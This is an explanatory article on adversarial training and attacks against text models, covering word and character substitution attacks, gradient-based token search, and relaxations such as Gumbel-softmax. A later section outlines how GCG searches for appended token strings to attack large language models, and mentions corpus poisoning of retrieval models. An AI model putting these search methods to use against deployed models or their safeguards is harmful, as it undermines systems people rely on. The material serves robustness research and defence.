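# Adversarial training for text models on discrete inputs

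## What is adversarial training, and what changes when the input is text?

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model more reliable by training it on inputs chosen to make it fail. At each step, a search procedure alters the training examples within set limits to raise the model's error, and the model then learns from the altered examples with their correct answers. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, which can misclassify an image after small changes to it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested a network that recognized handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. A single calculated adjustment to each image, which changed each pixel's brightness by at most 30% of its range, reduced accuracy to 6.4%.

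Text classifiers have the same weakness. They filter spam, flag abusive comments and sort reviews into positive and negative, so some people have reason to look for wording that gets past them. In *TextBugger*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) altered film reviews and fooled Amazon's commercial sentiment service in every attempt. Adversarial training has since spread beyond classifiers. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) applies it to models that retrieve documents, rerank search results or score other models' answers.

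### From a sentence to a prediction

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a software library for attacks on text models, uses the film review "Perfect performance by the actor" as an example. A neural network computes with numbers, so a classifier has to convert the review's words into numbers. It first splits the text into tokens, the units it reads. A token is a whole word in some models and a single character in others. BERT, a 2018 language model that is the target of many experiments in this field, keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into pieces.

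A lookup table then replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of real numbers. In the standard version of BERT, each vector has 768 numbers, so "perfect" becomes one point in a 768-dimensional space and "performance" another. The layers of the network combine these vectors and produce a score for each class, and a last step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. For this review, the classifier gave the "positive" class a probability of 99%.

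Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" makes the same classifier give "negative" a probability that rounds to 100%. A reader would see little difference, but the swap changes one of the network's input vectors, and every later layer computes from that vector.

Training uses a single number, the loss, to measure how wrong a prediction is. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. It is about 0.01 for the original review and more than 5.3 for the altered one, where the model gives "positive" a probability of less than half a percent.

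### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) that make the average loss on the training examples as small as possible. Adversarial training changes the quantity under the average. Every input $x$ gets a perturbation set $B(x)$, which holds all the altered versions that an attacker may use, and only the worst of them counts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in B(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

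Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $y$ for the correct label and $L$ for the loss. The goal is to choose the parameters that minimize the average, across inputs, of the largest loss in each input's perturbation set. Mądry and colleagues put adversarial training into this form and traced the idea back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published on it in 1939. The inner maximization searches for the worst $x'$, which means attacking the current model. The outer minimization trains the model to withstand that attack. If the outer minimization ended with a loss near zero, hardly any allowed change to a typical input could fool the model, whichever method the attacker used to find it.

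In practice, for each batch of examples, the inner search produces altered inputs, and the training algorithm then updates the parameters as though these were ordinary data. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the search finds the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that neither condition holds for real networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

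If the inner search returns a version of the input that is bad but far from the worst, the model trains on an easier problem than the one in the formula. For example, in the image experiments with large perturbations, networks trained against a crude one-step attack adapted to the narrow range of inputs it produced and had no resistance to a more thorough attack.

For images, the standard thorough search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point close to the original image and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. It then moves every pixel a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, brings any pixel that has passed the limit back within it, and repeats. Each step is $x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$,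 where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ brings the pixels back within the limit. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2 brightness levels each, on a scale of 0 to 255, and let no pixel end more than 8 levels from its original value, a change that is hard to see. PGD reached nearly the same loss from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, which suggests that it seldom misses a much more harmful change, or at least one that another gradient method would find.

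### What text takes away

PGD relies on being able to change a pixel slightly, but there is no small step between the words "perfect" and "spotless". The gradient gives a direction for moving the embedding of "perfect", but a short move in that direction ends at a point that belongs to no word. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, noted that adding a small difference to the original, as is done with images, has no direct meaning for symbols, and neither do the usual measures of that difference. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, gives the discreteness of tokens as one reason the image framework transfers badly to today's language models. In training, the inner maximization therefore becomes a search through combinations of edits.

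Edits to text, such as a changed word or a misspelling, are also visible to readers. *Generating Textual Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Models* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) points out that a spelling or grammar checker may detect them too. Researchers therefore consider a change fair if a person would still give the altered text the same label, rather than if the change is too small to see. They usually also require that the text keep its meaning and read naturally.

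That requirement is hard to meet because a single edit can change the correct answer. Deleting "not" reverses a review, whereas changing a few pixels does not turn a cat into another animal. Automatic word substitution often has this problem. The TextBugger experiments found that "better" is among the nearest neighbours of "worst" in some embedding spaces, since the two words appear in similar sentences. Whether an edit is harmless also depends on the task. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "a kid is running", which follows from "a kid with red hat is running". If the first sentence becomes "a girl is running", it no longer follows, but its sentiment is unchanged.

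The adversarial training objective holds the label $y$ fixed while $x'$ varies. If the perturbation set contains a text whose correct label differs from $y$, a good classifier will give that text a high loss. The inner maximization will therefore tend to select it, and the training step will then push the model towards a wrong answer.

### Defining the allowed changes by rule

The limit for an image can be one number. For text, somebody has to write rules. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, give each word $x_i$ a list $S(x,i)$ of allowed substitutes, the word itself included, and the perturbation set is then every text that takes one entry from each list:

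$$B(x) = \{x' : x'_i \in S(x,i) \text{ for every } i\}$$

Suppose "perfect" may become "spotless" or "flawless", "actor" may become "performer", and the other three words stay the same. The review then has 3 × 2 = 6 versions, including the original.

Papers build their substitution lists differently. Jia and colleagues took up to eight nearest neighbours of each word in an embedding space that other researchers had adjusted to push antonyms apart, and at test time they dropped substitutes that made the sentence much less probable under a language model. Jin and colleagues allowed up to 50 neighbours above a similarity threshold, all of the same part of speech. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) uses the ten closest words within a distance of 0.5. Giving all synonyms one shared embedding would remove the need for lists, since no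 substitution could make a difference, but it can also merge words with opposite meanings. When Jia and colleagues chained neighbour to neighbour, 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary ended up in a single class, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Other rules limit the text as a whole. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a comparison of defences, lets attackers change at most 30% of the words in a short news item and 10% in a long film review. It also requires a similarity of at least 0.84 between the original and the altered text, as scored by a separate encoder network. For spelling changes, the natural limit is edit distance, the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another. According to *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), some researchers add a stricter limit and allow a character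 to be replaced only by one from a neighbouring key, to imitate real typing errors.

All of these rules are imperfect stand-ins for a reader's judgement. When Jin and colleagues had people label original and altered texts, the two labels agreed for 92% of film reviews and 85% of sentence pairs. Researchers still disagree about how often popular attacks keep the label.

### Word, character and embedding changes

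Most of the research studies three types of change to the text. One type, the word-substitution attack, replaces words with synonyms or near-synonyms, such as "perfect" with "spotless".

Character edits change a word's spelling. Gao and colleagues use the sentence "this film has a special place in my heart", with "heart" changed to "herat". People read past the typo, but a model with a fixed dictionary of words has no entry for "herat". It represents the word with the same vector it uses for every unknown word, and so loses whatever "heart" contributed to the prediction. A model that splits rare words into pieces receives several unfamiliar fragments in place of one familiar token. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) is referring partly to this effect when it calls language "highly sensitive to tokenization".

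Embedding perturbations change the word vectors instead of the text. For example, the training procedure slightly shifts the 768 numbers in the vector for "perfect", keeping the total shift below a limit. Because vectors are continuous, PGD works almost as it does for pixels. However, the shifted vector normally corresponds to no word, so no attacker could type it and no reader could say whether its label is still right. The perturbations are used to train the model, and only experiments can show whether they help against edits that people can actually make.

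### Standard attacks and measures

Four attacks recur in the evaluations:

- **TextFooler**, from the paper by Jin and colleagues, ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the prediction, then swaps in synonyms that keep the part of speech and a minimum sentence similarity.
- **BERT-Attack**, which Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, introduced, ranks words in a similar way but has BERT propose replacements that suit the surrounding sentence.
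- **TextBugger** picks the most damaging of five edits to each important word; for "foolish" these are "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" and "silly".
- **DeepWordBug**, the method of Gao and colleagues, makes small spelling changes in the words that matter most to the prediction and keeps the edit distance low.

All four can work by querying the model for its output probabilities, without access to its internals. They are old for the field but still in use. *destroR* (2025), a study of models for Bangla, describes TextFooler as a standard baseline.

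Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test inputs. Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a given attack has searched for a failure. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve their goal. Attacks are only attempted on texts that the model already classifies correctly, so the last two measures do not add up to 100%. In Jin and colleagues' test on 1,000 film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6% under the TextFooler attack. The attack succeeded on 773 of the 909 reviews that BERT had classified correctly, a success rate of 85%. It changed 6.1% of the words on average and needed 1,134 queries per review. Many papers also report the number of queries, since a model that takes more queries to break is harder to attack in practice.

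The goal is to measure true robust accuracy, which Jia and colleagues define as the share of test inputs that the model gets right on every text in the perturbation set. For all but very short inputs, the set contains too many texts to check, so an attack checks only some of them. If the attack finds no failure, the input counts as correct, even though the attack may have missed one. Accuracy under a particular attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

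The gap appears with images when the perturbation set stays the same and only the attack's effort changes. One of Mądry and colleagues' digit networks scored 93.2% against PGD with 40 steps from a single start, and 89.3% against 100 steps from each of 20 starts. The spread between attacks is much wider with text. Morris and colleagues tested a small sentiment classifier whose clean accuracy was 77.3%. Its accuracy fell to 64.6% under HotFlip, an early attack that uses gradients to choose its edits, to 23.5% under DeepWordBug, and to 2.2% under TextFooler. These attacks differ in the edits they allow as well as in how well they search, so the figures can't be used to rank the searches. Testing with HotFlip alone would have made the classifier look fairly robust, but its accuracy is at most 2.2% against an opponent who can use any of the three attacks.

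The bound assumes that the attack's edits preserve the text's correct label. If an edit changes that label, an answer counted as wrong may be right, and the measured accuracy under attack can be too low.

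## Why is the worst-case text hard to find?

In principle, the inner maximization can be solved by running the model on every text in the perturbation set and keeping the one with the highest loss, but the number of texts grows exponentially with the number of replaceable words. If a sentence has five replaceable words with four alternatives each, every word has five options, counting the original, so the set holds 5<sup>5</sup> = 3,125 texts. Only 20 of them differ from the original by a single swap. In general, $W$ words with $T$ alternatives each give $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered texts, as Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) point out in *Searching for a Search Method*.

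In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, Ivgi and Berant (2021) estimated the average size of the set for a text in each of three standard English datasets. They took synonyms from a fixed dictionary and dropped those that changed the part of speech, shifted the meaning too far or made the text much less probable under a language model.

| Dataset | Words | Replaceable words | Synonyms per replaceable word | Possible texts |
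|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 8.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 27.7 |
| BoolQ (Wikipedia passages with a yes/no question) | 97.7 | 38.7 | 3.6 | 3.64 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 242.4 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 2.27 × 10<sup>64</sup> |

A computer can check every version of a typical SST-2 sentence, but checking every version of a BoolQ passage would take more than a billion years at a billion texts per second. The estimates are close to what the formula gives if every replaceable word may change. Ivgi and Berant's attacks could change only 10% of the words, but the same averages still give roughly 10<sup>37</sup> versions of an IMDB review. Adversarial training also has to repeat the search for every training example.

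### Interactions between words

The worst-case text is hard to find because words interact in their effect on the loss. Two swaps may do nothing alone but flip the prediction together, or each may raise the loss alone but cancel the other's effect when combined. If each word affected the loss independently, even a huge set of texts could be easy to search. We could find the swap that raises the loss most for each word separately and combine them to get the worst text, so the five-word example would take only 20 model runs.

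*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proves that finding the worst-case text is NP-hard for classifiers in general. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The proof uses subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. Roughly, changing a word corresponds to including a number in the sum, so an algorithm that always found the worst text would also solve subset sum. The result is about the hardest possible classifiers and doesn't show that any particular trained network is that hard to attack.

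The usual response is greedy search. It tries every one-word swap, keeps the one that raises the loss most, and repeats the process on the new text. In the five-word example, the first round takes 20 model runs. Each round settles one word, so the later rounds take 16, 12, 8 and 4. The total is 60 runs instead of 3,125, but the search leaves most combinations untested.

Lei and colleagues also worked out when greedy search comes with a guarantee. Let $f(S)$ be the highest score for a wrong answer that an attacker can reach by changing only the words in the set $S$. The function is submodular if, whenever $S$ is contained in a larger set $R$ and word $i$ is in neither,

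$$f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \;\ge\; f(R \cup \{i\}) - f(R).$$

If returns diminish, meaning that being allowed to change one more word adds at least as much gain early on as it does later, greedy search achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest gain possible with the same number of changed words.

They could prove the condition only for a heavily simplified convolutional network and a recurrent network with a single hidden unit, neither of which is much like BERT. Yoo and colleagues suspected from their experiments that attacks on transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, may be approximately submodular, but they left the question for future work.

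Even where the guarantee holds, greedy search may not fool the classifier. Suppose the best attack would raise the probability of the wrong class from 0.10 to 0.60. Greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of that gain. If it achieves only that, the probability rises to about 0.42 and the prediction stays correct. The resulting text is still useful for adversarial training because its loss is high, but an evaluation using greedy search would wrongly count the model as robust on this input.

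### Estimating a swap from the gradient

Greedy search uses nearly all its runs to test swaps that it then rejects. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to estimate the effect of every swap without trying it.

Suppose token $i$ stands at position $p$ and the attacker considers replacing it with token $j$. The swap moves the vector at that position from $e_i$ to $e_j$, a displacement of $e_j - e_i$. The gradient $g_p$ of the loss with respect to that vector shows how fast the loss rises in each direction. If the loss were a straight line over the whole distance, the change would be the displacement multiplied by the slope:

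$$L(x_{p:\,i \to j}) - L(x) \;\approx\; (e_j - e_i) \cdot g_p.$$

Suppose the embeddings are two-dimensional, with "perfect" at (1.0, 0.5), "flawless" at (0.9, 0.7) and "spotless" at (0.4, 0.9). Let the gradient be (−2, 1). The estimate for "flawless" is (−0.1)(−2) + (0.2)(1) = 0.4. For "spotless" it is (−0.6)(−2) + (0.4)(1) = 1.6, so the method would choose "spotless".

Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote the same quantity differently. They represented each token as a list of zeros with a 1 in that token's slot, and subtracted the derivative for the old token's slot from the derivative for the new token's slot. Later work often uses the embedding form. For example, *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it to pick token changes that make a model's written reasoning less useful for training a copy.

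This greatly reduces the computation. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradient at every position. A 30-token text with a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens has about 975,000 possible single swaps, and ranking them all then takes only multiplications.

The attack originally targeted a news classifier that reads text character by character. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto's centenary moved the classifier's prediction from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. When the attack could change up to 10% of the characters, it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the articles tested, counting only errors made with at least 90% confidence. It was much less successful at swapping whole words. The researchers required each replacement to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the original word, and they found only 41 successful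 examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the sentences that the classifier had labeled correctly. These strict rules leave few swaps to choose from, so the low success rate reflects the perturbation set more than the quality of the estimate.

### Where the estimate breaks down

The straight-line assumption is accurate only near the starting point, and another token's embedding is often far away. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) attributes the errors in gradient-based token search to this distance. Between "perfect" and "spotless", the loss may rise at first and then fall, and the gradient at "perfect" does not reflect this.

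In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) compared the gradient's ranking of swaps with the true ranking in attacks on document-retrieval models. The gradient ranked the best swap first only 9% of the time, but placed it in the top ten 58% of the time. The gradient is therefore a fairly good way to shortlist swaps, but a poor way to pick the single best one.

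Wu and colleagues instead used a local search to find "glitch tokens", which a model cannot reliably repeat. At each step, their method applied the estimate only to the 32 nearest neighbours of the current token, then ran the model on the eight most promising. The estimate is more accurate close to the current token, so fewer trial runs are wasted.

Making several swaps at once causes a separate problem. If two positions move by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the first-order estimate is the sum $\delta_1 \cdot g_1 + \delta_2 \cdot g_2$. It leaves out the interaction term $\delta_1^\top H_{12}\, \delta_2$, where the matrix $H_{12}$ describes how a move at one position changes the gradient at the other. This interaction makes the search hard. HotFlip's strongest attack therefore makes one change, recomputes the gradient on the changed text, and then picks the next. During adversarial training,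 Ebrahimi and colleagues applied all the top-ranked changes together to save time, so the model trained against a weaker search than the one they later tested it with.

Modern tokenizers also make the search harder because they split some words into pieces. Suppose a tokenizer keeps "perfect" whole but splits "spotless" into "spot" and "less". Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" then turns one vector into two, but the formula only compares one vector with another. The second piece has no counterpart in the original text, and every later token shifts by one place. Ivgi and Berant give this as one reason why gradient methods are much less effective on models that split words. An attacker can restrict the search to replacements with the same number of pieces, but that excludes synonyms just because the tokenizer splits them differently.

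### Searching by trial

The alternative is to run the model on candidate texts and look only at the output. This works with word pieces and needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes many runs.

TextFooler uses a version of greedy search that needs fewer model runs, because it ranks the words only once, by deleting each in turn, and then works down the list. In the five-word example, the ranking takes 5 runs and the swaps take at most 20, for a total of at most 25 instead of 60. For a text of $W$ words with $T$ alternatives each, the number of runs grows with $W \times T$, compared with $W^2 \times T$ for full greedy search.

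Beam search keeps the best $b$ texts after each round, rather than only the best one, and extends all of them. This takes about $b$ times as much computation as greedy search, but it helps because a text that ranks second after one swap can lead to the best text after two.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) applies genetic search, a method modelled on evolution, to word substitution. The algorithm keeps a population of altered texts and scores each by the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. It then picks pairs of parents, favouring high scores, and builds a child by taking each word at random from one parent or the other, before making a further substitution in the child. For example, if one candidate changes "green grapes are very tasty" to "green apples are highly tasty" and another changes only "tasty" to "delicious",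 their child may be "green apples are very delicious". Greedy search would reach that combination only if each swap along the way looked best at the time.

Yoo and colleagues compared these searches while keeping the allowed edits the same. The table gives their results for BERT on long business reviews from Yelp and on single sentences from film reviews. In these tests, the synonyms came from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations. Particle swarm search is another population method, in which each candidate also mixes with the best texts found so far.

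| Search | Yelp: success rate | Yelp: runs per success | Film sentences: success rate | Film sentences: runs per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by deletion | 54.3% | 238 | 54.0% | 40 |
| Greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 | 59.4% | 69 |
| Beam, width 8 | 67.3% | 9,674 | 65.8% | 303 |
| Genetic | 62.1% | 8,257 | 65.6% | 1,063 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 65.4% | 2,078 |

On Yelp, the most successful search needs about 120 times as many runs as the one that needs the fewest, and its success rate is 21 percentage points higher. The genetic algorithm seems a poor choice, since it beat the wide beam search in only one of 15 comparisons and usually needed more runs. The list of allowed words mattered more than the search method. With the same beam search on the same Yelp reviews, the success rate was 42.7% when replacements had to be close neighbours in an embedding space, and 95.6% when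 they came from HowNet, a database that breaks words into units of meaning.

That last result is a reason for caution about newer genetic attacks. In its best case, the genetic search in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE, an attack that uses BERT to propose replacements, cut it to 27.6%. But the genetic search changed almost twice as many words as BAE. It also had no part-of-speech rule, set no minimum similarity between the altered text and the original, and favoured words that fit the surrounding context even if they weren't synonyms. Some of the gain probably comes from these looser constraints rather than from the genetic search itself.

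### Choosing the position first, and going back

Ivgi and Berant's best-first search tackles the cost and the short-sightedness of greedy search separately.

To reduce the number of runs, the method splits each step into two choices, first the position and then the synonym. With $n$ replaceable words and $K$ synonyms for each, trying every swap takes on the order of $n \times K$ runs. The method instead tests one probe at each of the $n$ positions, picks a position, and tries only the $K$ synonyms there, which takes on the order of $n + K$ runs. For the average IMDB review, that is about 101 runs per step instead of 350. In the five-word example, the first step takes 9 runs instead of 20, and a search that changes all five words takes 35 instead of 60.

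To choose which word to replace, Ivgi and Berant found it more suitable to test each position with a randomly chosen synonym than with a mask. Masking a word measures how important it is, but the attack depends on how sensitive the model is to the exact wording. Testing only one synonym can miss a position where a different one would have made the attack succeed.

Best-first search can recover from a poor first choice because it keeps every scored text in a queue and always extends the one with the lowest probability. In one of their illustrations, a positive review has two promising first swaps. One lowers the probability of "positive" to 0.60 and the other to 0.65. Greedy search takes the first and never finds a text below 0.5, because the texts that the model misclassifies, at 0.40 and 0.45, can only be reached from the text at 0.65. Best-first search also starts with the text at 0.60,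 but when the continuations from there turn out worse than 0.65, it returns to the text at 0.65. Storing the queue takes almost no resources compared with running the model.

A model's measured robustness depends on the search the attack uses. Ivgi and Berant compared attacks that were allowed the same edits, so the differences in accuracy come from the search alone. On IMDB, where each attack could run the model at most 2,000 times per review, an ordinarily trained BERT had an accuracy of 70.2% under TextFooler's search, 54.1% under a genetic search and 49.9% under best-first search. On BoolQ, RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, had an accuracy of 67.7% under TextFooler's search. Simply testing random texts from the perturbation set lowered it to 62.1%, and best-first search lowered it to 50.2%.

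### From HotFlip to GCG

Attackers of large language models often have a much bigger space to search. The attacker adds a string of tokens to a request, and the string doesn't need to read naturally, so any token in the vocabulary can go in any position. Su and colleagues count about 10<sup>135</sup> possible strings for 30 positions and a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023, combines the gradient with trial runs. It uses HotFlip's estimate to shortlist promising replacements at each position. It then samples a batch of single-token changes from these shortlists, runs the model on each resulting text, keeps the one with the best measured loss and repeats. The gradient only has to shortlist good candidates, because the trial runs can then pick out the best of those sampled. According to Su and colleagues' figures,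 the gradient is far more reliable at finding good candidates than at finding the best one. Wu and colleagues say that both GCG and AutoPrompt, an earlier method of the same kind, depend on large batches for this reason. Each step therefore takes a lot of computation, and the search can still get stuck because it changes one token at a time.

*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) presents a software framework that puts 17 search algorithms behind one interface, so that researchers can compare them on equal terms. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran 14 of them on four open language models with the same amount of compute and ranked them by the lowest loss each reached. HotFlip came last by a clear margin. Methods that replace the discrete choice with a continuous one and convert the result back into tokens also ranked low. Two close variants of GCG led with average ranks of about 3 and 3.5, ahead of GCG itself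 at about 4.5. The order was much the same in attacks on retrieval models.

One version of a leading variant replaces the gradient with random numbers. Its average rank was about 5, and the difference from GCG's was not statistically significant. These methods may therefore get much of their strength from testing many candidates and keeping the best, rather than from the gradient. The result also means that hiding a model's gradients offers less protection than one might expect if an attacker can still measure the loss.

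The comparison only ranks the algorithms against one another. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss in any of those runs, so even the best algorithm may have stopped far above it.

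## How is the search made continuous, and what does that lose?

To use PGD on text, researchers replace the perturbation set with a continuous region in embedding space and search there. This replacement is called a relaxation. The region may be a ball around each word's embedding, the space enclosed by the embeddings of the word and its synonyms, or the set of all weighted mixtures of tokens. Its shape and size determine whether a result found there also holds for real text.

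### Balls and convex hulls

Suppose a sentiment classifier takes a single word as input and represents it with a two-dimensional embedding. "Good" is at (1, 0), "fine" at (0.6, 0.3) and "decent" at (0.5, −0.2). The positive score is the sum of the two coordinates, so the words score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.3. An attacker who can replace "good" with either of the other words will choose "decent", which lowers the score to 0.3.

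A norm ball contains every point within distance $\epsilon$ of the original embedding. The score falls fastest when both coordinates decrease equally, so the lowest score in the ball is $1 - \epsilon\sqrt{2}$. With a radius of 0.1, that is about 0.86. This ball contains no other word, since "fine" is 0.5 away from "good" and "decent" is about 0.54 away. Increasing the radius to 0.54 brings in both words, but the lowest score is then about 0.24, at the point (0.62, −0.38), where there is no word, and no word scores that low.

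The convex hull contains all weighted averages of the allowed words' embeddings:

$$\left\{\sum_j w_j\, e_j \;:\; w_j \ge 0,\ \sum_j w_j = 1\right\}.$$

The convex hull of three word vectors is a triangle whose corners are the real words. A mixture of the words has the score $1.0\,w_1 + 0.9\,w_2 + 0.3\,w_3$, which can't be lower than the smallest of the three individual scores. The minimum is 0.3, at the corner for "decent", because a linear function on a convex hull always has its lowest value at a corner.

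| Region around "good" | Contains all three words? | Area | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three words alone | Yes | 0 | 0.30 |
| Ball, radius 0.1 | No | 0.03 | 0.86 |
| Ball, radius 0.54 | Yes | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Smallest upright rectangle | Yes | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Convex hull | Yes | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The rectangle gives the right answer here only because "decent" has the lowest value on both coordinates. Jia and colleagues used the many-dimensional form of this rectangle. Dong, Ji and colleagues argue for the hull in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) because it is the smallest convex region that contains every allowed substitute, and they note that the unnecessary space in a rectangle can grow exponentially with the number of embedding dimensions.

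Ordinary PGD would have to bring each point back into the hull after every step, which is awkward because the corners move whenever training changes the embeddings. Dong and colleagues avoid this by giving each synonym an unrestricted number and applying a softmax, which turns the numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. Any numbers then give a point inside the hull, so the search can follow the gradient freely. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) starts from randomly drawn weights, and a draw very close to a corner approximates a real substitution.

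A deep network's score is not linear, so its lowest value in the triangle may lie between the words. The network might score "good" and "decent" as positive but their midpoint, (0.75, −0.1), as negative. The hull then contains a failure that an attacker could not produce by typing, because the midpoint does not correspond to a word.

### A distribution over tokens

The attack in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) searches for a probability distribution over texts, from which it can then draw real texts. Each position has one adjustable score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. At each position, the model receives the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. If the only tokens were "good", "fine" and "decent", these averages would fill the triangle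 from the example.

The attack should find probabilities that make the texts drawn from them fool the classifier. But drawing a token is a jump from one option to another, so it has no useful gradient. The Gumbel-softmax method gets around this in two steps. First, it adds an independent random number, drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, to each token's score. Picking the token with the highest total is then equivalent to drawing a token with the softmax probabilities. Second, it replaces the pick with another softmax, which does have a gradient:

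$$\tilde\pi_j = \frac{\exp\left((\Theta_j + g_j)/T\right)}{\sum_v \exp\left((\Theta_v + g_v)/T\right)}.$$

Here $\Theta_j$ is the score of token $j$, $g_j$ is its random number and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how evenly the weight is spread across the tokens. Suppose the totals for "good", "fine" and "decent" are 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0. At a temperature of 1, the weights are about 0.23, 0.14 and 0.63, and the mixture has a positive score of 0.55. At 0.1, "decent" has more than 99.9% of the weight and the positive score is almost exactly 0.3. A low temperature keeps the inputs close to real tokens, but the weights then barely respond to most small changes in the token scores, which makes the gradient less useful.

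When the search can use the whole vocabulary, the lowest-scoring replacement for "good" might be "awful", which is not a synonym. Guo and colleagues therefore add two penalties to the objective, one for text to which a language model assigns low probability and one for text whose meaning differs from the original. These constraints are soft, so the search can still produce penalized text if it increases the loss enough.

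After the search, the attack draws real texts. Some don't fool the model even when the relaxed loss is as low as intended, because the search optimized mixtures rather than real texts. The attack therefore draws up to 100 texts and stops at the first that succeeds. It reduced BERT's accuracy on news articles from 95.1% to 2.5%, compared with 10.6% under BERT-Attack, which uses only the model's outputs.

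Some of these successes are doubtful. In one example, the classifier predicts whether a rule about pesticide limits contradicts the sentence "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration in water". The attack changed "no" to "varying", and the classifier stopped predicting a contradiction. The edit changed the sentence's meaning, so the new prediction is arguably right.

The attack can replace tokens but not insert or delete them, and it takes about 20 seconds per text. At that rate, one pass over 20,000 training examples, processed one at a time, would take more than four and a half days, so the method is much better suited to testing a model than to the inner maximization. Researchers still use it as a baseline. *SPARTA* (2025), a study of models that find objects in images from written descriptions, adapted it for this purpose, and choosing the attack's settings took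 about 31 hours on 24 GPUs.

*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) also optimizes the token weights, but uses a projection instead of a softmax. After each gradient step, the method moves the weights to the nearest set that is non-negative and adds up to 1. For example, if a step leaves the weights at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.9, the projection subtracts 0.3 from each and sets negative results to zero, which gives 0.4, 0 and 0.6. This removes weak candidates altogether, while a softmax always leaves them some weight. A second projection limits how evenly the remaining weight can spread.

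### Directions that point at real words

A perturbation inside a ball can point anywhere, and usually no word lies in that direction. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, build each perturbation from directions that lead to real words. For a word at $e$ and a candidate replacement at $e_k$, the direction is

$$d_k = \frac{e_k - e}{\lVert e_k - e \rVert}, \qquad r = \sum_k \alpha_k d_k,$$

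where $r$ is the perturbation and the search chooses the weights $\alpha_k$. To save computation, only the word's ten nearest neighbours take part.

Moving from "good" towards "fine" lowers the example's score by 0.2 per unit of distance, and moving towards "decent" lowers it by 1.3, so nearly all the weight goes to "decent". A move of 0.1 in that direction lowers the score to 0.87, close to the 0.86 reached in the unrestricted ball. The perturbation can now be read as a move towards "decent", but it still stops far short of that word. The method restricts the direction of the move, and its length is set separately.

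Sato and colleagues compared the words that the two kinds of perturbation pointed to. In a text with a grammatical error, the unrestricted perturbation of "practise" pointed most nearly toward the misspelling "UNFORTUNETELY", while the restricted one pointed to "play", the correct word. In a positive review, the restricted perturbation of "better" pointed to "worse". Both restricted changes are understandable, but fully making either one would change the correct label.

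To turn a perturbation into text, the method finds the word with the largest perturbation and replaces it with the word that perturbation points to. In one example, changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" flipped the prediction from negative to positive, although the meaning stayed the same.

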